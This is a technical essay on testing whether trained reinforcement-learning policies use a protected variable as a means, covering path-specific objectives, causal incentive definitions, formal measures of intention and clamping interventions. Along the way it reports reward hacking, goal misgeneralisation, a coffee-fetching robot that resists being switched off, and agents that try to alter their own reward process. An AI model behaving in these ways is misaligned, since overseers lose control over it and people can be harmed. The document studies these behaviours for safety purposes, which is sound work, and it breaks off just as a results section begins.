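# Testing whether a trained policy acts through a protected variable

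## Why a safe objective does not settle what the policy does

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it observes. Engineers rarely write that rule by hand. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward, a number that scores what happened, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to collect more of it. Training favors any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what its users like, or by making its users easier to predict, for example by showing them posts that harden their opinions.

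Designers who want a system to get clicks without hardening users' opinions may decide that it must not use those opinions as a means, which makes them a protected variable. Other protected variables might include the market price of an asset, since moving it on purpose can be illegal, and the process that computes the reward. Researchers have devised training objectives under which a system gains nothing by acting through a protected variable. But training produces a particular policy, and experiments are needed to find out whether that policy uses the variable as a means. These experiments use terms from the theory of causation.

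### Actions, variables and causal paths

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, stating how its direct causes and chance determine it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, and both affect test results. Chance terms represent whatever the model leaves out, such as a flu outbreak.

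An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. A lecturer who only observes that poor attendance and poor results go together cannot rule out that illness explains both. If she caps attendance at twenty, the number in the room no longer depends on who is ill, and a change in the average result comes from the cap. The equations can also be used to calculate what the results would be if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance fell to what it would have been online. This isolates the indirect effect, which is the part of the action's effect that occurs through attendance.

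A diagram with three nodes can show how an action affects reward through a protected variable. One arrow runs from the action to the protected variable, another from the protected variable to the reward, and a third directly from the action to the reward. A causal path follows arrows in their own direction, so this diagram has two causal paths from the action to the reward, one direct and one through the protected variable. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the action has no equation until someone chooses a policy, which then serves as that equation. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable, meaning that influencing it is a useful means to higher reward, exactly when some causal path runs from the action through that variable to the reward. In the three-node diagram, removing either arrow on the path through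 the protected variable therefore rules out the incentive, whatever numbers the equations contain.

### Taking one path out of the reward

Designers often cannot write a penalty for changing a protected variable, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Penalizing a recommender for hardening opinions, for example, would require an agreed ranking of political views, which nobody has and which it may be unethical to draw up. If the protected variable is the mechanism that assigns reward, a system that alters the mechanism may also disable the penalty for altering it. The paper therefore proposes leaving the variable unscored and removing what the system would gain by changing it.

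They do this with a path-specific objective, which scores an action as if the protected variable had followed a default course. Write U(a, Z(a)) for the ordinary return from action a, where Z(a) is the course the protected variable takes after a. Pick a default action ā. In its simplest form the path-specific objective is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The first term lets the action affect everything except the protected variable, which behaves as it would have under the default. The second term is the same for every candidate action, so it does not affect which one scores best. When a task has several steps, scoring the first action requires an assumption about later ones. Farquhar and colleagues assume that these come from the policy the system currently predicts it will follow.

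The designer has to specify the variable's default course, and the paper describes three ways to do so. The most principled is to simulate how the variable would evolve under a trusted policy. A designer who cannot simulate the whole system can instead write a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself. The crudest option is to hold the variable at its present or initial value, which works if the designer expects it to change little. In all three cases, the default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that dependence would restore the path the designer meant to remove.

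The central proof removes from the task's diagram every arrow by which the present action, later actions or the unprotected part of the world could reach the protected variable. No causal path then leads from the action to that variable, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues there is no instrumental control incentive on it. Farquhar and colleagues then show that maximising the path-specific objective in the real task amounts to maximising ordinary return in the edited task. A policy that is optimal for the objective therefore has the incentives of the edited diagram.

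That result concerns optimal policies and which behavior the objective rewards. Farquhar and colleagues add that even an optimal policy may still affect the protected variable systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### The barging problem

They illustrate the method with a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent earns more reward if it reaches an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives late and earns only a small reward. The short path is fast enough, but a person standing beside a river is in the way, and the agent can push the person into the water. The person's position is the protected variable.

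| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | reward 0, person ends up in the river | nothing happens |

A policy that maximises ordinary reward barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. In a problem this simple, a penalty of 11 for barging would be enough to prevent this, because the same sequence would then total −1, which is worse than the long path. The method is meant for cases where nobody can say how large the penalty should be.

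Suppose we now train the policy on the path-specific objective, with the person's position held at its present value. While the person stands on the path, the objective scores each plan as if he will stay there. The short path then scores 0 even if the policy shoves him, so the long path is best, with a score of 1. If he has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the present value is "river", the short path scores 10, and the policy takes it. The policy therefore still responds to where the person is, but the objective no longer gives it a reason to move him.

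In the imagined world where the person cannot move, barging first and then taking the long path earns 0 + 1, the same as taking the long path at once, so the two plans tie unless delay lowers the reward. The objective removes barging's gain of 9 but doesn't penalize it, so only a tie-break or a slight discount on late rewards keeps the person out of the river. A policy that did barge would then find the person in the river, update, and collect the 10 after all. This doesn't contradict the proof, because an instrumental control incentive exists only if it appears under every optimal policy. But the proof alone gives the person fairly weak protection.

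### From the objective to the policy

Training adjusts a policy only a finite amount, so it does not produce optimal policies. Carey and colleagues call incentive analysis an imperfect predictor that assumes a system "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. The gap between trained and optimal policies could matter a good deal in the barging problem. A half-trained policy that still barges on its first move loses almost nothing under the path-specific objective, so the reward provides only a weak signal for correcting it.

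Evidence that learned behaviour can differ from what the reward incentivises is easiest to find where the incentive exists but the behaviour doesn't. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies language models trained on a reward with a loophole. The experimenters first primed the models with about 15,600 worked examples, of which only 1.2% exploited the loophole. Most of the models then learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning, but Llama3.1-8B never did, even though it had the same reward.

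The opposite failure is more worrying for protected variables. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a test for it in which one action always raises the present reward and lowers the reward at the next step. A myopic learner, which counts only present reward, should always take that action. Some learning algorithms that were supposed to be myopic learned to avoid it to get more reward later, because the training procedure reintroduced the incentive that their objective had excluded.

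A policy may also keep behaviour it learned earlier in training. Developers train most current systems in several stages, with different rewards or none, and a policy that learned to barge under the ordinary reward does not start afresh when training switches to the path-specific one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this kind of persistence in simple mazes. The study trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, 96 of them in two stages with a goal for each. It then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. After the second stage, features of the first goal still attracted agents, even when the second goal lacked them. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The networks were small and the mazes simple,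 but the persistence does not look like noise.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports something similar over a longer run. Its simulated learners spent 2,000 generations in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion, then 20,000 generations learning from humans. At the end, a network that kept replaying its earlier experience still committed violations about a tenth of the time. How much of an old habit survives presumably depends on how much old data remains in training.

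The clearest case from a deployed product is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces the models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet as goblin mentions increased there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the setting. Reusing the model's own outputs as later training data probably contributed to the increase. The case involved no protected variable and no harm, but a developer who relied on the incentives for ordinary answers would have predicted no goblin mentions in them.

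A policy can perform perfectly in training while following any of several rules. Suppose that in every training episode the person on the path wore a red coat. "Take the long path when someone blocks the short one" and "take the long path when there is red ahead" would earn identical rewards, so training does not favor either one. If the person then wore blue, a policy following the second rule might do anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The paper raises the same problem for a language model whose output is scored by a grader, which may be a person, a model or a program. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues a high score from the grader behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

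A policy that learns the wrong rule can still follow it competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese, and in one environment the cheese was usually in a corner. All the training methods did well on levels where finding the cheese meant going to the corner. On levels where the cheese was elsewhere, the policies that missed it were still competent enough to reach the corner.

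*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both make the same policies optimal in every training situation. Suppose the goals diverge badly in some other situation, and the training method may return any agent that is capable in the training situations. Then it may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those situations. The lemma establishes only that this is possible, and its assumption about the training method is strong. Real training favours some rules over others. For example, Brown and Young's agents generalised by shape more readily than by colour. This is evidence against treating all the rules that fit the training situations as equally likely, but the bias helps only if it favours the rule the designers intended, and for most protected variables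 nobody knows whether it does.

The objective itself may also be unsound, because computing it requires a causal model and the designer's model may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues list as a limitation that their approach requires knowing the causal relationships, though some of these follow from how the system is built. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the causal graph is difficult to draw in real settings, where it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that states such as beliefs are hard to observe. They also point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects their objective requires, so a designer has to compute them in a simulator or make further assumptions.

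The barging problem shows how one wrong forecast can make a harmful policy optimal under the designer's own objective. If the designer's default course has the person leaving by the next step, when in fact he stays, the objective scores the short path at 10 from the second step onwards, whatever the agent does first. Barging and walking uselessly into the person are then both among the best opening moves, but only barging goes on to earn the 10 in the real world. The long path scores only 1, so it is not optimal. Training on this objective could therefore yield a policy that pushes people into rivers. Friedl and colleagues add that the agent's model of its environment can also differ from the true environment, which is a second source of error.

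Finally, a policy can affect the protected variable without any incentive to do so. The agent may brush against the person on its way to the long path and knock him in. The definition used by Everitt and colleagues deliberately excludes such side effects. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim safety only for stable variables, meaning those unlikely to be harmed by actions that were not aimed at them. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They have no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

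*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The player loses, attributes the loss to the sword and buys one. A designer can protect the player's ranking of the items by predicting purchases as if that ranking had not changed. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, and that knowledge still counts towards the predicted purchases. If knowledge and ranking carry information about each other, Armstrong argues, the system can learn to behave as if it were working on the ranking. Everitt agreed in reply that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced, and said his team had added the word "instrumental" to the term to mark the difference. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects. The disagreement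 matters for testing because a policy of the kind Armstrong describes would move the protected variable in a consistent, profitable-looking direction without using it as a means to its objective.

An observer who sees the trained agent shove someone into the river therefore knows little about why it did so. The agent may have shoved him to open the short route, or it may have been repeating an old habit, reacting to a blue coat, or stumbling. A test must determine whether the policy's actions, or the rewards it collects, depend on the causal path from the action through the person's position to the ice cream.

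## Deciding which kind of dependence to test

Before designing an experiment, a tester has to choose which of four claims about a policy to test. All four are true of a policy that shoves a person into a river to get at an ice cream. The policy responds to his position, since it would have left him alone had he stood elsewhere. Its action changes his position, it earns more reward because of the change, and it acts in order to bring the change about. Other policies do only some of these things, and designers who object to one may not mind another.

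### Four claims and their measures

Z₀ is the protected variable before the policy acts, and Z₁ is the same variable afterwards. They need separate symbols because the causal models used here have no loops, so a variable cannot be both a cause and an effect of the same action. Everitt and colleagues likewise draw a user's original opinions and influenced opinions as separate nodes. The policy's action is a, and ā is a reference action, such as walking carefully down the long path without touching anybody.

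The policy responds to the variable if setting the variable from outside changes what the policy does. The measure is a difference in action probabilities:

P(a | do(Z₀ = z)) − P(a | do(Z₀ = z′)).

If the policy barges 90% of the time when a tester places the person on the path and never when she places him in the river, the difference is 0.9.

The policy influences the variable if its action changes where the variable is likely to end up:

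P(Z₁ = z | do(a)) − P(Z₁ = z | do(ā)).

Barging always puts the person in the river and a careful walk never does, so the difference is 1. This calculation does not use reward.

The policy gains through the variable if some of its return depends on that influence. With Z(a) again standing for the course the variable takes after a, the indirect effect on return is the average, over chance, of

U(a, Z(a)) − U(a, Z(ā)).

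The gain through the variable is the return the policy would lose if it took the same actions but the variable behaved as it would have under the reference action. Barging and then taking the short path earns 10, but the same steps earn 0 if the person stays put, so the gain through his position is 10. The path-specific objective scores the rest of the plan's advantage over the long path. The long path earns 1, so the rest is 0 − 1 = −1. The two parts add up to 9, the plan's total advantage.

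A tester can also compute an indirect effect by keeping the reference action and changing only the variable, as U(ā, Z(a)) − U(ā, Z(ā)). In the river problem this gives 1 − 1 = 0, because the long path has the same utility wherever the person is. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the policy gains nothing by shoving him. Keeping the policy's own action instead avoids this mistake.

The policy acts in order to change the variable if the change is its reason for acting. Measuring this takes a policy oracle, Γ, which is a map from each possible intervention on the environment to the policy the system would then adopt. If M is the environment as it stands and π is the policy the system adopts there, the system shows behavioural intention when

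Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Z₁ held at the value π gives it).

In words, the system would do something else if the outcome it brings about were going to happen anyway. (A frozen policy cannot adopt a new policy, which complicates the definition.)

Four policies for the river problem give four different patterns:

| Policy | Responds to his position | Changes his position | Gain through his position | Changes course if his final position is certain anyway |
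|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barges if he blocks the short path, then takes it | yes | yes | 10 | yes |
| Takes the long path if he blocks the short one | yes | no | 0 | no |
| Always takes the long path, knocking him in on the way | no | yes | 0 | no |
| Always barges first, out of habit, then takes the short path | no | yes | 10 | no |

The policy that habitually barges through would pass a test of response alone or a test of intention alone, even though it gets a reward of 10 every time it pushes someone into the water. The test of response would also flag the policy that goes around people, which is the one designers want.

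### What the incentive definitions leave open

Everitt and colleagues define two incentives that correspond to response and gain. In their terms, a policy responds to a variable X if some intervention do(X = x) would change its decision in at least one setting of the chance variables. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to it.

The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and the high school they attended. In the model, race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the grade through the quality of education. Gender affects neither the school nor the grade. An accurate predictor uses the school, so it responds to race even though it never observes race. It can ignore gender without losing accuracy, so there is no response incentive on gender. In general, a response incentive on X is possible exactly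 when a causal path from X to the decision remains after deleting from the diagram every observation that adds nothing useful to the others. If the university stops showing the predictor which school an applicant attended, the path from race disappears.

An instrumental control incentive concerns gain. It exists on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d such that

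E[U | π*, with X as d would leave it] ≠ E[U | π*].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects everything else. If the first copy affects utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

Both definitions quantify over all optimal policies, so they describe a decision problem and don't determine what a given trained policy does. The grade predictor has no incentive to respond to gender, but a particular predictor could still learn and use a chance association between gender and grades in its training data. To test a trained policy, one substitutes it for "every optimal policy" in the same expressions, which gives the measures of response and gain set out above.

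The incentive definitions also assume a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, a common design in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) learns to predict how much reward they will bring. The actor's only objective is a good score from the critic. Under the single-decision definition, it has no incentive to control the state of the world to get reward, but it behaves as if it were trying to do so.

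Some authors also apply the idea of intention to the design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), for instance, counts an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This criterion may suit questions about the developer's responsibility, but it would give the wrong answer for a policy that barges because of something it learned under an earlier reward.

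### Intention as a reason for acting

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their book on multiagent systems, called the search for one "the road to hell". The definitions that suit experiments go back to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). That paper starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to it.

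Their own example shows why the idea needs refining. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If the bomb could not affect one of them, he would still plant it to kill the other, so by the simple test he intends neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest sufficient set of outcomes. Take some set O of the outcomes that action a affects, hold them at the values a would give them, and let the agent choose again. The agent intends to affect everything in O if some alternative a′ is now at least as good as a,

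E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with O as a would leave it)],

and no smaller set within O would have been enough. For Louis the smallest set contains both deaths. Had he wanted only Rufus dead, holding both deaths fixed would still satisfy the inequality, but so would holding Rufus's death alone, and Sibella's would drop out as a side effect.

The analyst chooses the reference set of alternatives, and this choice can change the verdict. Suppose a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and running either costs 1. He picks the first, for a net value of 8. If the reference set contains every alternative, he appears to intend only the schools, because the other programme would give him 9 if 5 schools were guaranteed either way. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends both, because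 doing nothing would be better than the programme only if both the 5 schools and the 4 clinics were guaranteed. The verdict on a protected variable can depend on the reference set in the same way, so a tester should state what else the policy could have done.

The verdict also depends on which events the model represents as separate variables. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If it has a variable only for the death, that person intends the death. In the river problem, the verdict on the same shove could likewise depend on whether the designer protects the person's position or his life.

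Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the smallest sufficient set but criticize how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get from a variable to a particular outcome. Under that earlier definition, the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system whose goal is to keep its user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the recommender, but the recommender cannot influence whether this happens. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

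Their replacement, subjective intention, compares whole policies and specifies the circumstances in which an outcome is intended. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings of the chance variables in which each is to be held fixed. An agent with policy π intends the outcomes in Y, in those settings, if for some alternative policy π̂

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as π would leave it in the settings W],

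and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. The settings in which the user is asleep drop out of W, because he would "watch" in them whatever the recommender did. The model here is the agent's own picture of the world, so an agent cannot intend an outcome that it does not believe it can affect.

Ward and colleagues separate means from side effects with an example in which Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the payment is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40, the fire leaves him 60 better off. If he were going to get the payment anyway, he would spare the garage, because that would be worth 100 rather than 60. He therefore intends to collect the payment. If the car were going to burn anyway, sparing the garage would still be worth 0, and he would still burn it down, so destroying the car is a side effect, even if Bob knew it would happen.

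Now suppose losing the car lowers Bob's utility by 10, so the fire is worth 50. He still does not intend to destroy the car. But there is an instrumental control incentive on it under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because a fire that spared the car would be worth 60 and their inequality counts losses as well as gains. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives require the same kind of causal path, from the action through the outcome to utility. The car lies on such a path, but Bob has the incentive without the intention. A measurement of gain should therefore record whether the gain is positive or negative.

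### Reading intention from behaviour

The subjective definition depends on an agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to extract from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore define behavioural intention, which replaces the comparison of utilities with a change in policy that an experimenter could observe. It also uses a model of the actual environment instead of the agent's beliefs about it. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes in Y if holding them at the values its policy produces would lead it to adopt a different policy, and holding any smaller set of them would not.

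Behavioural and subjective intention provably coincide if the system meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, which means that under every intervention it adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility. It must also break ties against π, choosing π over an alternative only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof uses the fact that π's return doesn't change when outcomes are held fixed at the values π already produces. Suppose the system switches to π̂ once the outcomes are certain. Because the system is optimal, π̂'s return in the altered world is at least as high as π's, which equals π's original return. This is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π̂'s return in the altered world is strictly higher than π's, an optimal system can't keep π. If the returns are equal, an optimal system could choose either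 policy, and it switches only because of the rule about ties.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to go there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer went to the end once the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin.

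### Where the definitions can mislead

The example of Louis's two victims shows that holding a single variable fixed can mislead a tester. Suppose a recommender shows divisive posts both because hardened opinions make its users click more and because the posts themselves hold attention, and either reason would be enough on its own. If a tester holds opinions fixed, the recommender still shows the posts because they hold attention, so she might conclude that opinions were never a reason. Under the definition they were, because the smallest sufficient set contains both opinions and attention.

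A full check would try every set of outcomes that includes the protected variable, and ten outcomes give 512 such sets. Ward and colleagues call this infeasible in practice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is computationally hard, but show that it becomes tractable if the sets can contain only a few outcomes. Testers could first hold the protected variable fixed alone, then together with the most plausible rival sources of reward.

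The system can be indifferent in the river problem itself. If the person is certain to be in the river, barging first and then taking the short path earns 0 + 10, the same as taking the short path at once. An optimal system might therefore keep barging, and the behavioural test would then detect no intention to put him there. By the subjective definition, the system does intend it, since a tie satisfies the inequality. The behavioural test also could not distinguish this system from one that barges out of habit. A small penalty for each step would break the tie and distinguish the two, provided the experimenters let the system adapt to it.

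The definitions can also classify an outcome as intended when it isn't. Suppose that barging is impossible, and that anyone who takes the long path brushes past the person and knocks him into the river. The agent takes the long path for a reward of 1, because the short path yields 0 while the person is in the way. If he were certain to end up in the river whatever the agent did, the short path would yield 10, and an optimal agent would switch to it. Both of Ward and colleagues' definitions therefore count knocking him in as intended. Yet the agent gained nothing by it, since the long path yields 1 whether or not he is in the river. The policy changes because guaranteeing the outcome makes the short path more rewarding. A tester who also measures gain would find 1 − 1 = 0 and could recognise the error.

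Finally, many systems adapt without being rational. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to anything that changes its policy under intervention, and they consider this more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a utility maximiser. A thermostat that shuts off the heating when the sun warms the room would meet the definition. Retraining a network can also change its policy just because the random numbers differ, so a tester needs a comparison run that retrains the network without fixing anything relevant.

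*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) reports a stricter standard from the legal scholar Duff, under which someone who intends an outcome wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A model-free agent learns which actions are rewarded without learning what they lead to, so it is doubtful that it has such a belief. This probably matters little for most safety purposes, because a recommender that hardens opinions to a certain level and then stops, as a thermostat does with heat, is unwelcome whether or not it believes anything.

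It matters more whether the experimenters' causal model matches the system's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which a man sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Anyone whose model treated the pedestrian and the uncle as one person from the start could wrongly conclude that the man ran him over on purpose.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a graded measure that needs no adaptation at all. They compute the highest and lowest probabilities of an event that any reasonable policy could achieve, and locate the actual policy between them:

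(P_policy − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If a car's policy gives a collision a probability of 0.5, and the lowest and highest probabilities any policy could give it are 0.1 and 0.6, the quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. The denominator is the scope of agency. When it is small, the policy had little control over the event, and the quotient is little evidence of intention. The measure works on a frozen policy, but computing the two extremes requires a full model of the environment.

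The quotient handles side effects poorly when it is used on only one scenario. Bob's fire makes the destruction of Alice's car about as likely as any action could, so the quotient would be close to 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues recommend varying the scenario when the evidence is inconclusive, which would also help here. If Alice parks in another street and Bob still burns his own garage, the quotient for her car falls to nearly 0.

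### Matching the claim to the requirement

Rules against discrimination concern how a system responds to a protected variable. If gender must not affect who gets an interview, the test is whether decisions change when gender does, whatever the system's purpose. A narrower rule may prohibit only some of gender's effects. Everitt, Fox and colleagues raise the case in which gender affects a hiring decision only through the degree a person took. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether it covers that effect.

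Designers want a system to respond to its off switch by stopping when someone presses the button. They also want it to leave the button alone, which is a separate requirement about influence or intention. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that resists attempts to switch it off because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. The robot would not resist if it were certain to stay on anyway, so by their definition it intends to stay on.

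If a change in the variable is itself the harm, influence is the kind of dependence to test. Putting a person in a river harms him whether the agent does it on purpose, by habit or by accident, and a requirement that users' opinions not harden has to cover side effects too. A developer who has trained a system on a path-specific objective usually makes the weaker claim that the system does not gain from changing the variable, and measuring gain tests that claim directly. Carey and colleagues warn that another variable may act as a proxy for the protected one, as the player's knowledge could in the sword example, so a tester may need to measure gain through the proxy too.

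Legal rules against manipulation often depend on intention, which the law may define more broadly than Ward and colleagues do. Their definitions cover direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. Under the broader notion of indirect intent, someone who bombs a plane to collect its insurance also intends the deaths on board, because they are almost certain to follow. Testing a policy against that standard would require both a measurement of influence and evidence that the system could foresee the effect.

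The claims are not independent, so ruling one out can make another test unnecessary. If the policy's action makes no difference to the variable, U(a, Z(a)) and U(a, Z(ā)) are equal and there is no gain to measure. But an agent can intend to change the variable without influencing it, because intention depends on what the agent believes it can do. A policy that tries to alter its own reward process inside a sealed test environment may change nothing and gain nothing, in which case tests of influence and gain would not detect the attempt.

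Intention is also the most useful of the four for predicting what happens after designers block a route. A fence along the river would probably stop the habitual barger from doing harm, but an agent that barges to clear the path still has a reason to move the person and may find another way.

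## Choosing the intervention

To find out whether a policy depends on a person's position, a tester has to intervene on that position and observe the result. She often uses a clamp, which holds a variable at a chosen value whatever the policy does. She has to decide which value to hold, whether the clamp lasts for one episode or all of them, and whether the policy can detect it. The same policy can pass or fail depending on these decisions.

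### Which value to hold

The value the tester should give the variable depends on the claim she is testing. To test for response, she needs two values to compare, such as a person on the path and a person in the river. To test for intention, she needs the outcome that the policy itself brings about. Gain is harder to test because she needs the course the variable would have taken under the reference action, and she may not know it.

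Freezing the variable at its starting value can overstate how much a policy gains by changing it. Suppose the person on the path is about to go for a swim, and will be in the river after the agent's first move whatever the agent does. A policy that shoves him and then takes the short path earns 10. If the tester keeps him on the path, the same policy earns 0, so she records a gain of 10. If she instead lets him go into the river as he would have anyway, the policy still earns 10, so it gained nothing by shoving him.

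When chance also affects the variable, the right value differs from episode to episode. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to handle this, which is to infer the chance terms from what happened, make the change, and recalculate the outcome with the same chance terms. This is easy in a simulator because the tester can reuse the random numbers. She runs an episode with the reference action, records where the person goes, and replays that path while the policy under test acts. Outside a simulator, she cannot run the same episode twice.

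### One episode or all of them

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) pairs every variable in a causal model with a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. In the river problem, one mechanism is the rule that a shove puts the person in the water. An object-level intervention changes a variable's value in one episode, after the policy is fixed, and leaves the mechanism unchanged. A mechanism intervention changes the mechanism, and the system can learn about the change and adapt.

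Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for one episode and the mouse doesn't notice, it still chooses right. If she puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten from now on, a mouse that learns from past episodes will start choosing left.

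Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of intervention differ in what the decision-makers know, not in the order of events. They describe a firm whose hiring program can see whether applicants went to university but not whether they are hard-working. Half of the applicants are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to an applicant's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard-working applicant and 2 for a lazy one. In one stable outcome, nobody goes to university, and the program hires everyone but would reject anyone with a degree. If someone makes every applicant go to university without the firm knowing, the program rejects them all and their average payoff is −1.5. If the firm knows in advance, it does better by hiring them all, and their average payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

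An intervention can also be too weak. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) distinguishes hard interventions, which assign a variable a fixed value, from soft ones, which change its behaviour in any other way. Suppose a tester makes barging work only half the time and retrains the policy. Even if the policy gets only one try and has to take the long path if that fails, barging is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, compared with 1 for going round. The policy will keep barging, and the tester might conclude that its behaviour has nothing to do with moving the person. To rule that out, she has to make the person's position completely independent of the shove.

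### What is able to adapt

A frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, can react only to what it observes. If an experimenter changes the effect of the policy's actions and nothing it observes reveals the change, the policy will behave as it did before.

This matters for the definition of an agent that Kenton and colleagues propose, which is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, if someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The learned policy is generally not an agent once it is frozen, but the training process is,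 because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

A frozen policy's failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence about why it acts. Retraining shows what the combination of reward, environment and learning algorithm is sensitive to, which is different from testing the existing policy. The developer deploys that particular policy, and it may have habits that a second training run would not reproduce. A policy can also harm people, for example by pushing them into rivers, even if it isn't an agent by this definition.

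The words "in general" allow for policies that learn without changing their parameters. A language model can learn from the text it is given that the situation has changed. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to its prompt well enough that their behavioural definition of intention approximately applies to it. In one demonstration, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When Ward and colleagues added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek medical help.

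Such a sentence only approximates a clamp, because it states that the outcome is certain without making it certain, and the model may ignore or disbelieve it. Because the wording of an answer varies with small details of the prompt, Ward and colleagues counted a change of policy only if the meaning of the answer changed.

A policy may notice a clamp only after it has started acting. Suppose a policy with a memory shoves the person, sees that he hasn't moved, and takes the long path instead. Its return falls from 10 to 1, whereas it would have fallen to 0 if the policy had kept shoving. The drop of 9 understates the gain through his position, which is 10, because that gain is defined with the policy's actions held fixed. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this by recording the policy's actions without the clamp and replaying them with it.

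### Results for the barging problem

The tests below compare two policies for the river problem. One was trained on ordinary reward and barges whenever the person blocks the short path. The other was trained on the path-specific objective and takes the long path if he is in the way, and the short path if he is already in the river. Returns are in ordinary reward, and the person starts on the path unless the table gives another position.

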